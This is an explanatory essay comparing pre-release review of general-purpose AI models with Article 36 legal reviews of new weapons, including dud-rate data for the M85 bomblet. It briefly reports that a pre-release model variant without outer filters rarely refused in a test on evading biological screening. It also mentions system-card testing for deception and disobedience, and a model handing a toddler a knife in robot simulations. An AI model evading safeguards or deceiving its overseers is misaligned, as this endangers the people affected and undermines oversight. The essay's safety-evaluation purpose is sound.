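# Reviewing general-purpose AI before release when its uses are not yet known

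## What is reviewed before release, and why its uses are unknown

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that its developer did not build for any single stated use. The well-known chatbots run on such models. The same model can draft a letter, write software, transcribe a photographed page or work through a chemistry problem, depending on what the user asks for. GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a typical recent example. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The accompanying demonstrations include a completed US tax form and a model of a car transmission.

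A pre-deployment review is a formal assessment before release that ends in a decision, or in advice, on whether to release the model. Reviewers of most products can start from the intended use. For example, a child's car seat is meant to protect a child in a crash, so they can test it in a simulated crash. Reviewers of a general-purpose model can't start this way because the people who will decide what to use it for don't have it yet.

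### Hosted and open-weight release

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. GPT-6 Astra was released this way, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users of the ChatGPT chatbot. Programmers could also reach it through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can log and filter requests, close an account, change the model quickly or switch it off.

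An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without connecting to the developer, so the developer cannot see the requests, block the user or take the model back. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the old copies will still work.

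For a reviewer, this mostly changes the consequences of a mistake. If releasing a hosted model turns out badly, the developer can at least stop the harm from continuing, but it cannot undo a decision to publish weights.

### Four terms

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves or what it can do. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts new ones in the firm's style. Fine-tuning can also add an ability the model lacked or make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

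Tool access is a model's ability to act through other systems, such as a browser, an email account, a program that runs code, or a robot. A model with tools can book a flight or send a message itself, rather than only producing an answer for someone to read.

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are part of the model, such as refusals that the developer has trained into it. Others operate outside it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of use.

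Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. They may rewrite their instructions, train the model further on the task, or give it better tools. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a patient user may get more out of it than the testers did.

### One version at one moment

Developers already do a good deal of testing before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of release, covers attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, hostile instructions hidden in material it reads, answers on health, invented facts, and several kinds of deception and disobedience. But testers can only examine the current version of a model, with its current safeguards and tools. The harm it does depends on people who have not started using it, training that others may add later, and software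 that nobody has connected to it yet.

The version that reviewers test may also change before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio assessed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for biological abilities that someone could misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated candidates for launch on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio worked with several variants of the model that had different safeguards. In a test about evading screening, variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, but an early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test, so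 the finding about the early variant was out of date by launch.

Tools can change the result just as much. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes giving several language models control of a range of robot bodies, some simulated and one real. When the models had to direct a simulated robot arm themselves, even the best completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. When the researchers added a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated joint movements, models could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments. The researchers concluded that a model's score depended as much on the robot body and the means of control as on the model. Whether a model can control a robot therefore depends on what connects it to the motors, which users can change after the review.

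The same experiments illustrate elicitation. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed roughly one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while each model generated its next command. Without the pauses, they would have measured the models' slowness, which faster hardware can remove, and learned little about their skill.

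Hacking is a more serious example than robots. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. The range of possible connections is also growing. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that people can now connect any digital tool to an AI agent, and may soon be able to connect any robot or any device on the internet.

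### Two uses that surfaced after release

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra showed off its 3D modelling but did not include robotics in the headline list of strengths. People began to wonder whether a model that good at spatial reasoning could also move things. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, the following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. Other people soon used it to slice cucumbers, solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and drive a car around a parking lot. It briefly led a public ranking of robot-control models, ahead of models that specialists had built for the job. However, it was slow, stopping for seconds at a time between movements. One doctoral student in robotics told Williams that it was "not very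 useful" yet but that its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

Systematic measurement came later still, on 25 November, when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days earlier, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor line. Yet across all the models, only five dishes in 90 attempts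 ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A reviewer probably could not have predicted this pattern from a list of the model's strengths.

The second case needs no hardware. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), people using AI had cracked most of that list between mid-September and mid-October. One of them, a 27-year-old AI engineer named Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 military letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Church said he had to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Working from a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, the model transcribed the marks and broke the code in six hours. Those two skills normally belong to different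 specialists, as The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out. Researchers had already been developing AI specifically for ciphers, but dozens of solutions came from the public release of general-purpose models.

These uses were less surprising than the headlines suggest. Code-breaking is an obvious thing to try on a capable model. Berman and colleagues had written in July that they expected future models to be better at robotics, and the person with the paintbrushes worked for OpenAI, so the company may well have had some idea. But people outside the company could not have known on release day how well each use would work, for whom, and with what equipment. A reviewer can often predict the broad kind of use and still be badly wrong about the details, which determine how much harm is possible. An engineer who deciphers Napoleon's letters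 harms nobody, but it would be much more worrying if a newcomer to biology could get a specialist's result in an evening or two.

A safety result from one use can also fail to hold in a new one. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and one, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in a real home. Still, the results mean that a reviewer who tests a model only in conversation learns rather little about how it would behave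 when controlling a robot.

### Why weapons reviews are a useful comparison

States have faced a related problem for decades when reviewing new weapons. In a weapons review, a state makes its own legal assessment of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes this a treaty duty for many states. The same weapon can be used lawfully or unlawfully, depending on where and against whom a soldier uses it. Reviewers must therefore assess the weapon's normal or expected use, but they need not foresee every possible misuse.

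The closest parallel to reviewing general-purpose AI is the legal review of military AI. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that the lawfulness of many such systems depends more on the circumstances of their use than on their design. In their view, a good review should therefore state the conditions under which a system is lawful to use, rather than just label it "permitted" or "prohibited". They also describe a difficulty that chatbot reviewers would recognise, which is that a legal review ordinarily takes place at one defined point, while suppliers keep updating and retraining the software after the armed forces have it.

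Weapons reviews differ from AI reviews in who receives the product. A state reviews weapons for its own forces. It chooses who carries them, trains those people, gives them orders and can punish them, so a condition in the review ("not in populated areas", for instance) can become an order. The state also knows why it is buying the weapon, which gives "normal or expected use" some meaning. A general-purpose model goes to the public, whom the developer does not command. A developer that hosts its model can enforce some conditions through filters and account checks, but once the weights are released it can enforce almost nothing. Military reviewers also have a body of law to apply, whereas existing schemes for reviewing AI models are newer and do not share one standard.

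### Model A

A single hypothetical case makes the steps of a review easier to follow. Model A is a general-purpose model that takes in text and images and produces text and code. Its developer releases it in stages over nine months.

| Month | What the developer does | What people can then do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases Model A as a hosted model | Send requests, which the developer can log, filter or block |
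| 2 | Opens a fine-tuning service | Retrain their own versions on their own data, still on the developer's computers |
| 5 | Adds browser and email tools | Have the model visit websites, fill in forms and send messages |
| 9 | Publishes the weights | Run, retrain and connect the model however they like, out of the developer's sight |

Model A receives 100 million requests a day. Suppose one request in a million is for some harmful use that nobody thought of before release. The hosted service then receives about 100 such requests every day. A reviewer who tried 10,000 requests before release, drawn at random from the same mix, would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Even this estimate is optimistic, because there is no real traffic to sample from until the model is released.

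If traffic stays level, the hosted service will have handled about 27 billion requests by the time the weights come out in month 9. After that, the daily request count will no longer measure total use of Model A, because nobody can count requests run on downloaded copies.

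## How states review new weapons

### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

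These terms are broad. A means of warfare can be equipment that harms nobody itself but directly helps a force to attack. McClelland, then the British Army lawyer who reviewed the country's land equipment, gives the example of a mine-clearing vehicle in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) also lists laser designators, data links and software that processes target data. A method of warfare is a way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing. "New" means new to the state in question, so an army that buys another country's old artillery still has to review it.

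The treaty doesn't set out a procedure for reviewing weapons. During the negotiations some delegates proposed an international committee to judge them, but the final text left each state to review its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, later published detailed advice in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006).

### Who has to review

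More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, though fewer than 20 are known to hold reviews. Whether Article 36 also binds states that have not joined is disputed. It would if it had become customary law, a rule that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC instead argues that every state must review its weapons because international law forbids the use of illegal ones, and a state can hardly obey that ban without finding out which of its weapons are illegal.

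Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes a middle position. So few states review weapons that it is hard to show that Article 36 is itself customary law. But all states have a customary duty to respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them, and Buchan thinks this implies some legal check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The implied duty is narrower than Article 36 because it would not begin when a state first studies a weapon and would not require a check against other bodies of law, such as human rights law.

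The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review their weapons anyway. Sweden and the United States both set up formal review procedures in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The US government has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and it describes its own reviews as policy. The policy is meant to ensure that weapons comply with American law and with the international rules that bind the country, including arms control treaties and the law of war.

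Israel gives a similar reason. Binding directives of the Israel Defense Forces require a legal review before a weapon project is formally approved. The Israeli diplomat Maya Yaron told a UN meeting that reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare (Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*). Any state also has a financial motive. Developing a weapon can take years, and it is much cheaper to learn at the start that soldiers won't be allowed to use it.

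### Normal or expected use

Reviewers could not meet a literal duty to consider every circumstance. A soldier can use an ordinary rifle to shoot a prisoner, and a pilot can drop an accurate bomb on a hospital. If reviewers had to count such acts against the weapon, they would reject nearly everything and learn nothing about which weapons are worse.

The ICRC's official 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use" because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited". The commentary contrasts poison, which is unlawful in itself, with a precise weapon that remains lawful even if someone breaks the law by using it to attack civilians.

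According to the ICRC, reviewers must look at how forces will actually use a weapon on the battlefield as well as at its design and intended purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot narrow the review by stating a harmless purpose. Reviewers can learn how forces will use the weapon from military doctrine, rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force) and operating procedures. Israel's reviewers likewise consider the planned uses and the normal circumstances of use, but exclude misapplication that "lies outside the scope of purposes for which it was acquired".

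A system can endanger civilians even when it is used as expected. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an AI system that Israel used in its war with Hamas to track people to their homes after marking them as targets. Human operators decided whether to attack. Because the system was meant to find people at home, where family and neighbours might be close by, a reviewer could not dismiss the danger to civilians as misuse. Buchan argues that legal reviewers would have to warn commanders of the risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and make commanders consider precautions such as waiting or using a smaller munition.

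### "In some or all circumstances"

Article 36 requires reviewers to determine whether a weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. They must therefore look for situations in which its expected use would break the law, and they can approve the weapon on the condition that it is used only within stated limits. If the test covered only weapons that are illegal in all circumstances, reviewers could only approve or reject a weapon, and most would pass because few are unlawful however they are used.

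In an invented example, an army wants to buy a rocket that can kill or injure people up to 150 metres from where it lands, an area of about 0.07 square kilometres. That area would contain an average of 0.35 civilians in farmland with five per square kilometre, and about 350 in a town with 5,000 per square kilometre.

One general rule forbids weapons and attacks that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians. Another, called proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Firing the rocket at a supply truck in an empty field would be lawful, but firing it at the same truck in the middle of the town would not, because 350 civilian casualties would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying one truck.

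The second attack may still be an expected use. If the army plans to fight in towns and fire rockets at military vehicles there, the reviewer has to assess that attack. The reviewer need not analyse a crew deliberately firing at a crowded market, because that is misuse of the rocket.

The ICRC uses a weapon with a very wide destructive radius as its own example, and advises the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval. Suppose the rocket normally lands within 50 metres of its aim point. Someone 200 metres from the target could then be hurt, so the condition might read:

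> Do not use this weapon against a target within 200 metres of civilians or civilian buildings unless the commander has assessed the expected harm to civilians and judged it not excessive compared with the military advantage.

The exception exists because proportionality depends on the target, which the reviewer can't know in advance. It also leaves much to the commander's judgment. A flat ban within 200 metres would be easier to follow and check, but it would forbid some attacks that the law allows.

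The reviewer could also ask for a different rocket. If a smaller warhead cut the dangerous radius from 150 metres to 50, the danger area would shrink to a ninth of its size, and the average number of civilians inside it in town would fall to about 39. That is still far too many to endanger in an attack on a truck, so the condition would have to stay, though its distance could drop to 100 metres.

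How much a reviewer can usefully decide about such cases is debatable. The US Department of Defense holds that targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, since their answers may depend on the facts of a particular operation. The ICRC accepts that commanders usually apply these rules in the field, but thinks a reviewer can learn something beforehand from a weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects. This is clearly true of the rocket, because the problem is apparent without knowing which town it would be fired at.

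### From notification to record

A review starts when someone tells the reviewers about a new or modified weapon. The ICRC advises states to require early notice from every office that studies, develops, buys or modifies weapons. British military lawyers give advice when the defence ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. In an emergency they can review a weapon orally and write the full advice afterwards.

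According to McClelland, the timing of legal advice matters because the people running a weapons purchase make decisions at set moments, on military and commercial grounds, and may not properly consider advice that arrives at any other time. McClelland adds that project managers change posts every two or three years, so lawyers have to keep reminding new ones that legal review exists.

Some items do not go on to a full review. In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department can decide that an item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, in which case it does not go to the reviewing commission. British lawyers write what they call a "non-review" for items such as a new tactical radio, which records that they considered the item and why they stopped.

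If an item goes further, the office proposing it supplies a file. According to the ICRC's list, the file should contain a full technical description, the intended targets and how the weapon does damage. Reviewers also need performance data, such as accuracy, failure rates and the size of the area affected. The rocket's 150-metre radius and 50-metre error would come from this part of the file.

Medical data cover the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate, and whether doctors could recognise and treat the injuries in field conditions. A weapon that injures people by means other than explosion or a projectile needs closer study, including of whether it causes permanent physical or psychological effects. The file should also cover damage to the natural environment, how long it would last and whether it would be reversible. Few lawyers can judge all this alone, so the ICRC advises states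 to involve doctors, engineers, military officers and environmental experts.

The ICRC also wants reviewers to have the power to demand more information and order tests. A state buying a weapon cannot rely on the seller's or another state's opinion alone that it is legal, because the buyer may be bound by different treaties or plan to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered. In Britain, the lawyers ask for trial results and computer modelling, and send their draft to the procurement team, which checks that the lawyers have understood the technology. They cite the documents they relied on in footnotes so that later readers can see the evidence for the conclusion.

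Once the file is complete, reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, for example, and lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The answer can depend on the state. New Zealand has joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, so its reviewers must apply that ban. US policy in 2017 still described cluster munitions as legitimate weapons. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, follows the 2006 guide's sequence of checks but adds newer agreements, including the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

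If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to the rules that cover every weapon. At a 2016 meeting reported in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, Marie Van Hoofstat, a legal adviser at the Belgian defence ministry, said the main questions are whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, whether it would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and whether it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The United States and Israel word the first two questions similarly but leave the environment off their short lists, perhaps because the environmental rule appears in the Protocol, which neither has joined.

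The question about suffering is probably the hardest, and the ICRC once tried to answer it with numbers. Its SIrUS Project, which grew out of a 1996 symposium, used data from ICRC hospitals to propose four criteria. Under one, a weapon would cause superfluous injury if its design led to the deaths of more than 25% of casualties in the field or more than 5% in hospital. Government experts welcomed the attention to medical evidence but criticised the scheme at a meeting in 2001. McClelland explains that the figures left out military necessity, and that nobody can call an injury superfluous without knowing what the weapon was needed for. Reviewers still use such data, but they weigh them against the weapon's military purpose.

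A weapon may also be so novel that no existing rule covers it. The ICRC advises reviewers to consider such a weapon against "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause. Lawyers disagree about how much force these phrases have. Buchan thinks they help interpret other rules but do not prohibit a weapon on their own. Belgium's reviewers keep the clause in mind but do not apply it as a separate test.

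The reviewers can then clear the weapon, clear it with restrictions, ask for design changes, or find it unlawful. In the ICRC's view, it is "difficult to justify" buying a weapon without a favourable finding, and the purchase should stop if the law prohibits the weapon.

Conditions have to reach the people who use the weapon. The ICRC wants states to put them into the rules of engagement or the standard operating procedures. McClelland objects to using the rules of engagement, because commanders write those for a particular operation and a reviewer cannot anticipate them years earlier. The objection seems right for many rules of engagement but weaker for operating procedures. The 200-metre limit, for example, comes from the rocket's blast and accuracy, which are the same in every operation, so it could go into the manual.

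Finally, the reviewers file the decision. The archive helps them treat similar weapons alike and gives them a starting point when someone proposes a modified version or new evidence reopens a case. Outsiders usually see little of the archive because it contains military and commercial secrets.

### Who decides, and who can order tests

States have set up quite different institutions to carry out these steps. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent governments a questionnaire and published the results for nine countries (Boulanin and Verbruggen, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, 2017). The table shows the review arrangements in six of them as of December 2017.

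| State | Who reviews and who decides | Does the advice bind? | Who can order or run tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A commission of six defence ministry members advises the Chief of Defence | No, but the armed forces usually follow it | The commission can run its own tests where possible |
| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry makes the legal assessment; the procurement decision also weighs political, military and financial factors | Yes, unless overruled | The steering group can request further assessments; a project team supervises testing |
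| Netherlands | A working group investigates, a commission advises and the Minister of Defence decides | The minister's decision binds all the armed forces | The commission can ask the service that wants the weapon, the producer or a research institute |
| Sweden | A government-appointed delegation, independent of the armed forces, approves or does not approve | No, and the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government | The authority that asked must ensure proper testing; the delegation can ask for more information |
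| United Kingdom | Military lawyers review the weapon for the defence ministry | They issue it as formal legal advice | The ministry can run independent tests |
| United States | Authorised attorneys give an opinion to the part of the military buying the weapon | The military may not buy the weapon until it meets the legal requirements | Mainly the military's own test organisations |

Whether a review is formally binding is only a partial guide to its effect. Belgium's review produces non-binding advice that the armed forces usually follow, while Germany's assessment is binding but can be overruled. New Zealand is a clearer case, because the armed forces cannot bring a weapon into service without a binding decision from the Director of Defence Legal Services, and the procedure includes no appeal. A single official can also act faster than a committee of senior people, who may find it hard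 to meet, although McClelland warns that one reviewer with many weapons to assess also becomes a bottleneck.

A department of Belgium's Royal Military Academy fires non-lethal projectiles at dummies and models their impact on the human body. Using these studies, the commission could suggest lawful ways to use such weapons and recommend guidelines for users, including safe distances, which it could not have set without the measurements.

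In Germany, the steering group decides case by case whether to review dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. It may review a system whose intended use "clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare". A general-purpose AI model that the ministry bought to help select targets would probably be reviewed, but the same model bought to draft letters probably would not. The rule depends on the ministry knowing, when it buys a system, how it will use the system.

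German reviewers also check that there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which the country's forces could use a new weapon lawfully. The forces cannot introduce a weapon that fails this test, even if it has some lawful use. The test seems sensible. A weapon that is lawful only in an empty desert would pass a very literal reading of the law, but it would be of little use to an army that expects to fight in Europe, and a commander might be tempted to ignore the limits on its use.

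British reviews involve several checks by colleagues. The reviewing team has a lawyer from each of the navy, army and air force, and sits outside the chain of command of all three. One lawyer follows a weapon through its development and drafts the advice, which can record limits on use, and a second must approve and sign it. Britain does its own review even when an ally has already examined the same weapon. The Dutch can accept a foreign government's assessment if they trust that government or if it is willing to explain its reasoning, but they never accept a private manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient.

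The United States has no single reviewing body. The army, navy and air force have their own regulations, and each needs its own legal review even if another service has already cleared the weapon. In general, an American attorney acting alone cannot impose conditions on how troops use a weapon. The attorney can recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but other officials issue them, often for reasons unrelated to law. An American reviewer could recommend the 200-metre limit for the rocket, but someone else would have to adopt it. In 2017, certain autonomous weapons also needed separate policy approval from three senior officials, both before formal development began and before the weapon reached the forces.

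More recent guidance elsewhere still allows conditional approval. An Australian defence guide of April 2024, which Buchan quotes, allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. If tests showed that the vehicle could tell soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but did much worse otherwise, the reviewer could give commanders a checklist of those conditions.

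The Netherlands stands out for how often it attaches conditions to its approvals. Its commission, founded in 1978, can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. By 2017 it had cleared only "very few" types of weapon or ammunition without conditions, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that all its other opinions contained some condition or restriction. Once the minister agrees, the conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence. All the armed forces must obey them, so a Dutch version of the 200-metre limit would be a binding order.

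When Dutch reviewers are heading towards rejecting a weapon, they warn the service that asked for it, which can then withdraw its request or propose something else. Some weapons that would have failed may therefore never appear in the record as rejections.

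## Where weapons reviews fall short

The arrangements described so far come from the minority of states that review weapons and are willing to discuss their reviews. Critics have found weaknesses even in these states' reviews.

### How many states hold reviews

The usual estimate, that fewer than 20 of the more than 170 states bound by Article 36 hold reviews, dates from 2015 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a better one. Buchan used it in 2026 and took it from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), which gives no source. The same figure had appeared by November 2015 in a SIPRI press release, *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy*. In the report being announced, Boulanin (2015) wrote that the "vast majority" of states had no review procedure.

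Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, put the number at "less than thirty", citing Boulanin's work and an earlier article, Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2013), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*. The two estimates are compatible, but they show how rough the counting is. They may also measure different things, since the 2015 figure counts states with a formal mechanism, while The Strategist writes of states that conduct reviews. A state can have a formal mechanism and seldom use it. Another might ask an official to look at each purchase, which Buchan thinks the treaty provision allows, and outsiders might never hear about it.

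On either estimate, most states bound by the duty do not visibly carry it out. Twenty states would be under 12% of those bound, and thirty would be under 18%. The true shares are slightly lower, because the United States and Israel conduct reviews but are not bound by the Protocol.

Counting states probably overstates the problem, since a country that buys a few rifles counts as much as a major arms producer. The states known to hold reviews include the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel, and Russia outlined a procedure during international talks on autonomous weapons. A large share of the world's new weapons may therefore get some legal check. But the countries that import those weapons have their own treaties to obey, and many apparently don't check whether the weapons comply. In 2019, Australia and New Zealand were the only Asia–Pacific countries on record as holding reviews.

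Weapons reviews fall short partly because of cost. The Strategist points out that the evidence reviewers need gets more expensive as weapons become more complex. The ICRC has responded by helping states learn from each other. In late 2018 it brought representatives of 13 countries to Australia for a three-day seminar on reviews.

Defenders of the present system also argue that not every state needs the same elaborate review process. Boulanin reports that the American lawyer W. Hays Parks considered having a review programme more important than its form. That seems right for a small country, which could do a decent job with one lawyer who can consult a doctor and an engineer. States can also start late, as Switzerland did when it began systematic reviews in 2007, thirty years after states adopted the Protocol.

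### Secret results

A state doesn't have to publish a review, or even disclose that it is holding one, and no international body checks its reviews. The ICRC says other parties to the Protocol can ask what procedures a state has set up, but this doesn't give them a right to see the findings.

Some national laws allow limited public access to weapons reviews. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, anyone in Sweden can request the record of decisions and any unclassified documents, and New Zealand's official information law may also give the public access. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need them for their work.

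There are good reasons to keep some results secret. If an enemy learned that an army may not normally fire its rockets at targets within 200 metres of civilians, the enemy could park its trucks 150 metres from a village and expect fewer attacks.

Buchan writes that secrecy can lead to reviews of uneven intensity, and to doubt about whether states conduct them rigorously or at all. The campaign group Article 36 says there is a lack of evidence that reviews have ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. This is a serious criticism, but secrecy makes it hard to interpret. If Dutch reviewers warn that a weapon is likely to fail and the army withdraws its request, the review has worked, but outsiders see no more than they would if reviewers approved everything.

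Goussac and Liivoja propose that states publish their review process but keep the results confidential. A state could explain how it conducts reviews, when in a system's life it does so, and which standards it applies. Other states would then have some reason to trust that the reviews are real. France has recommended that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices.

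This kind of openness has already been useful. Because of Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium, outsiders know that the Dutch attach conditions to nearly every approval and that Sweden's delegation holds only about two or three reviews a year. But outsiders can't tell from a description of a good process whether reviewers followed it or asked hard questions about a particular weapon.

States could go further without revealing much by publishing how many weapons they reviewed each year, how many they approved with conditions, and how many the armed forces changed or withdrew. Sweden's delegation already sends its government an annual report. Published totals would begin to show whether reviews ever stop a weapon.

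### Relying on the maker's data

Reviewers often learn how a weapon performs from the company selling it or from the officials who want to buy it. Sweden's delegation relies on documents from the authority that asked for the review, though it can request more if the test results look unscientific or are hard to interpret. Belgian reviewers always ask for the manufacturer's technical description. The Dutch decide case by case whether a manufacturer's data are enough, based partly on their past dealings with the company. They at least check the producer's figures against public sources.

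This reliance is understandable because the maker has usually tested the weapon more than anyone else, and repeating all those tests would be slow and expensive. Goussac and Liivoja, in an earlier post in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), treat industry's performance data as a resource that states should plan to use. The danger is that the maker also decides what to measure, under what conditions, and how to describe the result.

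A review can also leave out a factor that turns out to matter, such as a weapon's reliability. Dutch reviewers do not usually consider reliability because the purchasing process already examines it closely, to protect the troops and the budget. This division of labour is sensible for many weapons. It works less well for a munition that stays dangerous after it fails, because a buyer may see a dud only as a wasted round and overlook the danger to farmers who work the field.

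### The M85 bomblet

The M85 is a cluster submunition, one of many bomblets that a single shell scatters over an area. Israel Military Industries developed it to reduce the high failure rates of older American designs. A typical artillery shell carries 49 M85s, each weighing about 300 grams, and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. They should explode on landing. If one does not, a self-destruct device is supposed to set it off shortly afterwards. Any that still fail are duds, which can kill people who later find them.

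Manufacturers and several governments said that fewer than 1% of M85 submunitions became duds. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked this claim against what Israeli shells had left behind in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. They studied six strike sites in detail. At three, the evidence was good enough to calculate failure rates, which were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At the other three, they could say only that the rate was well above 1%.

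| Where the figure comes from | M85 failure rate |
|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% (104 duds from 9,408 bomblets) |
| Earlier tests of Norway's stock | 2.04% |
| Tests of British stock in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Southern Iraq, 2003 | Roughly 4–8%, from one expert's recollection |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6% or more, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The Lebanese sites were not a random sample. King and colleagues acknowledge that clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, so strikes that left none are missing. By a rough calculation, if the true failure rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds. If every strike were a single shell, the strikes in the sample would average about 1.3 duds each, or 2.6% of their bomblets. The bias could therefore make a 1% failure rate look like 2.6%, but hardly like 10%.

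A different clearance group estimated a dud rate of only 1.5–3% at one site, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. To measure the bomblet alone, King and colleagues left out duds from shells that had failed to open properly, including 43 at a single site. They did not present their figures as an average for the whole war. Still, the gap between dud rates in tests and in the field looks real and large.

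The test conditions explain much of the gap between the M85's performance in tests and in war. The Norwegians fired their shells onto a flat field of sand and gravel, where bomblets land hard and their impact fuzes work well. In war, bomblets can catch in trees or sink into soft ground, gun crews make mistakes, and old ammunition deteriorates. King and colleagues expected the M85 to do worse elsewhere than in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and the crews were professionals under little stress.

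Averages also hid some of the variation. According to an annex to *M85*, Norwegian testers in 2006 recorded a failure rate of 0.92% with a weaker propellant charge and 1.47% with a stronger one, which makes the shell spin faster. The overall rate was 1.11% because they fired twice as many bomblets with the weaker charge. With equal numbers, it would have been about 1.2%. The difference is small, but it shows that a single failure rate depends on the mix of conditions testers choose.

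The definition of failure mattered even more. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only duds whose fuzes were armed. When Norwegian defence researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds through a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 18 exploded, although the researchers had believed that unarmed duds would not explode if someone disturbed them. About half the duds that King and colleagues analysed in Lebanon were armed, so even counting only armed duds gave a rate of around 5%.

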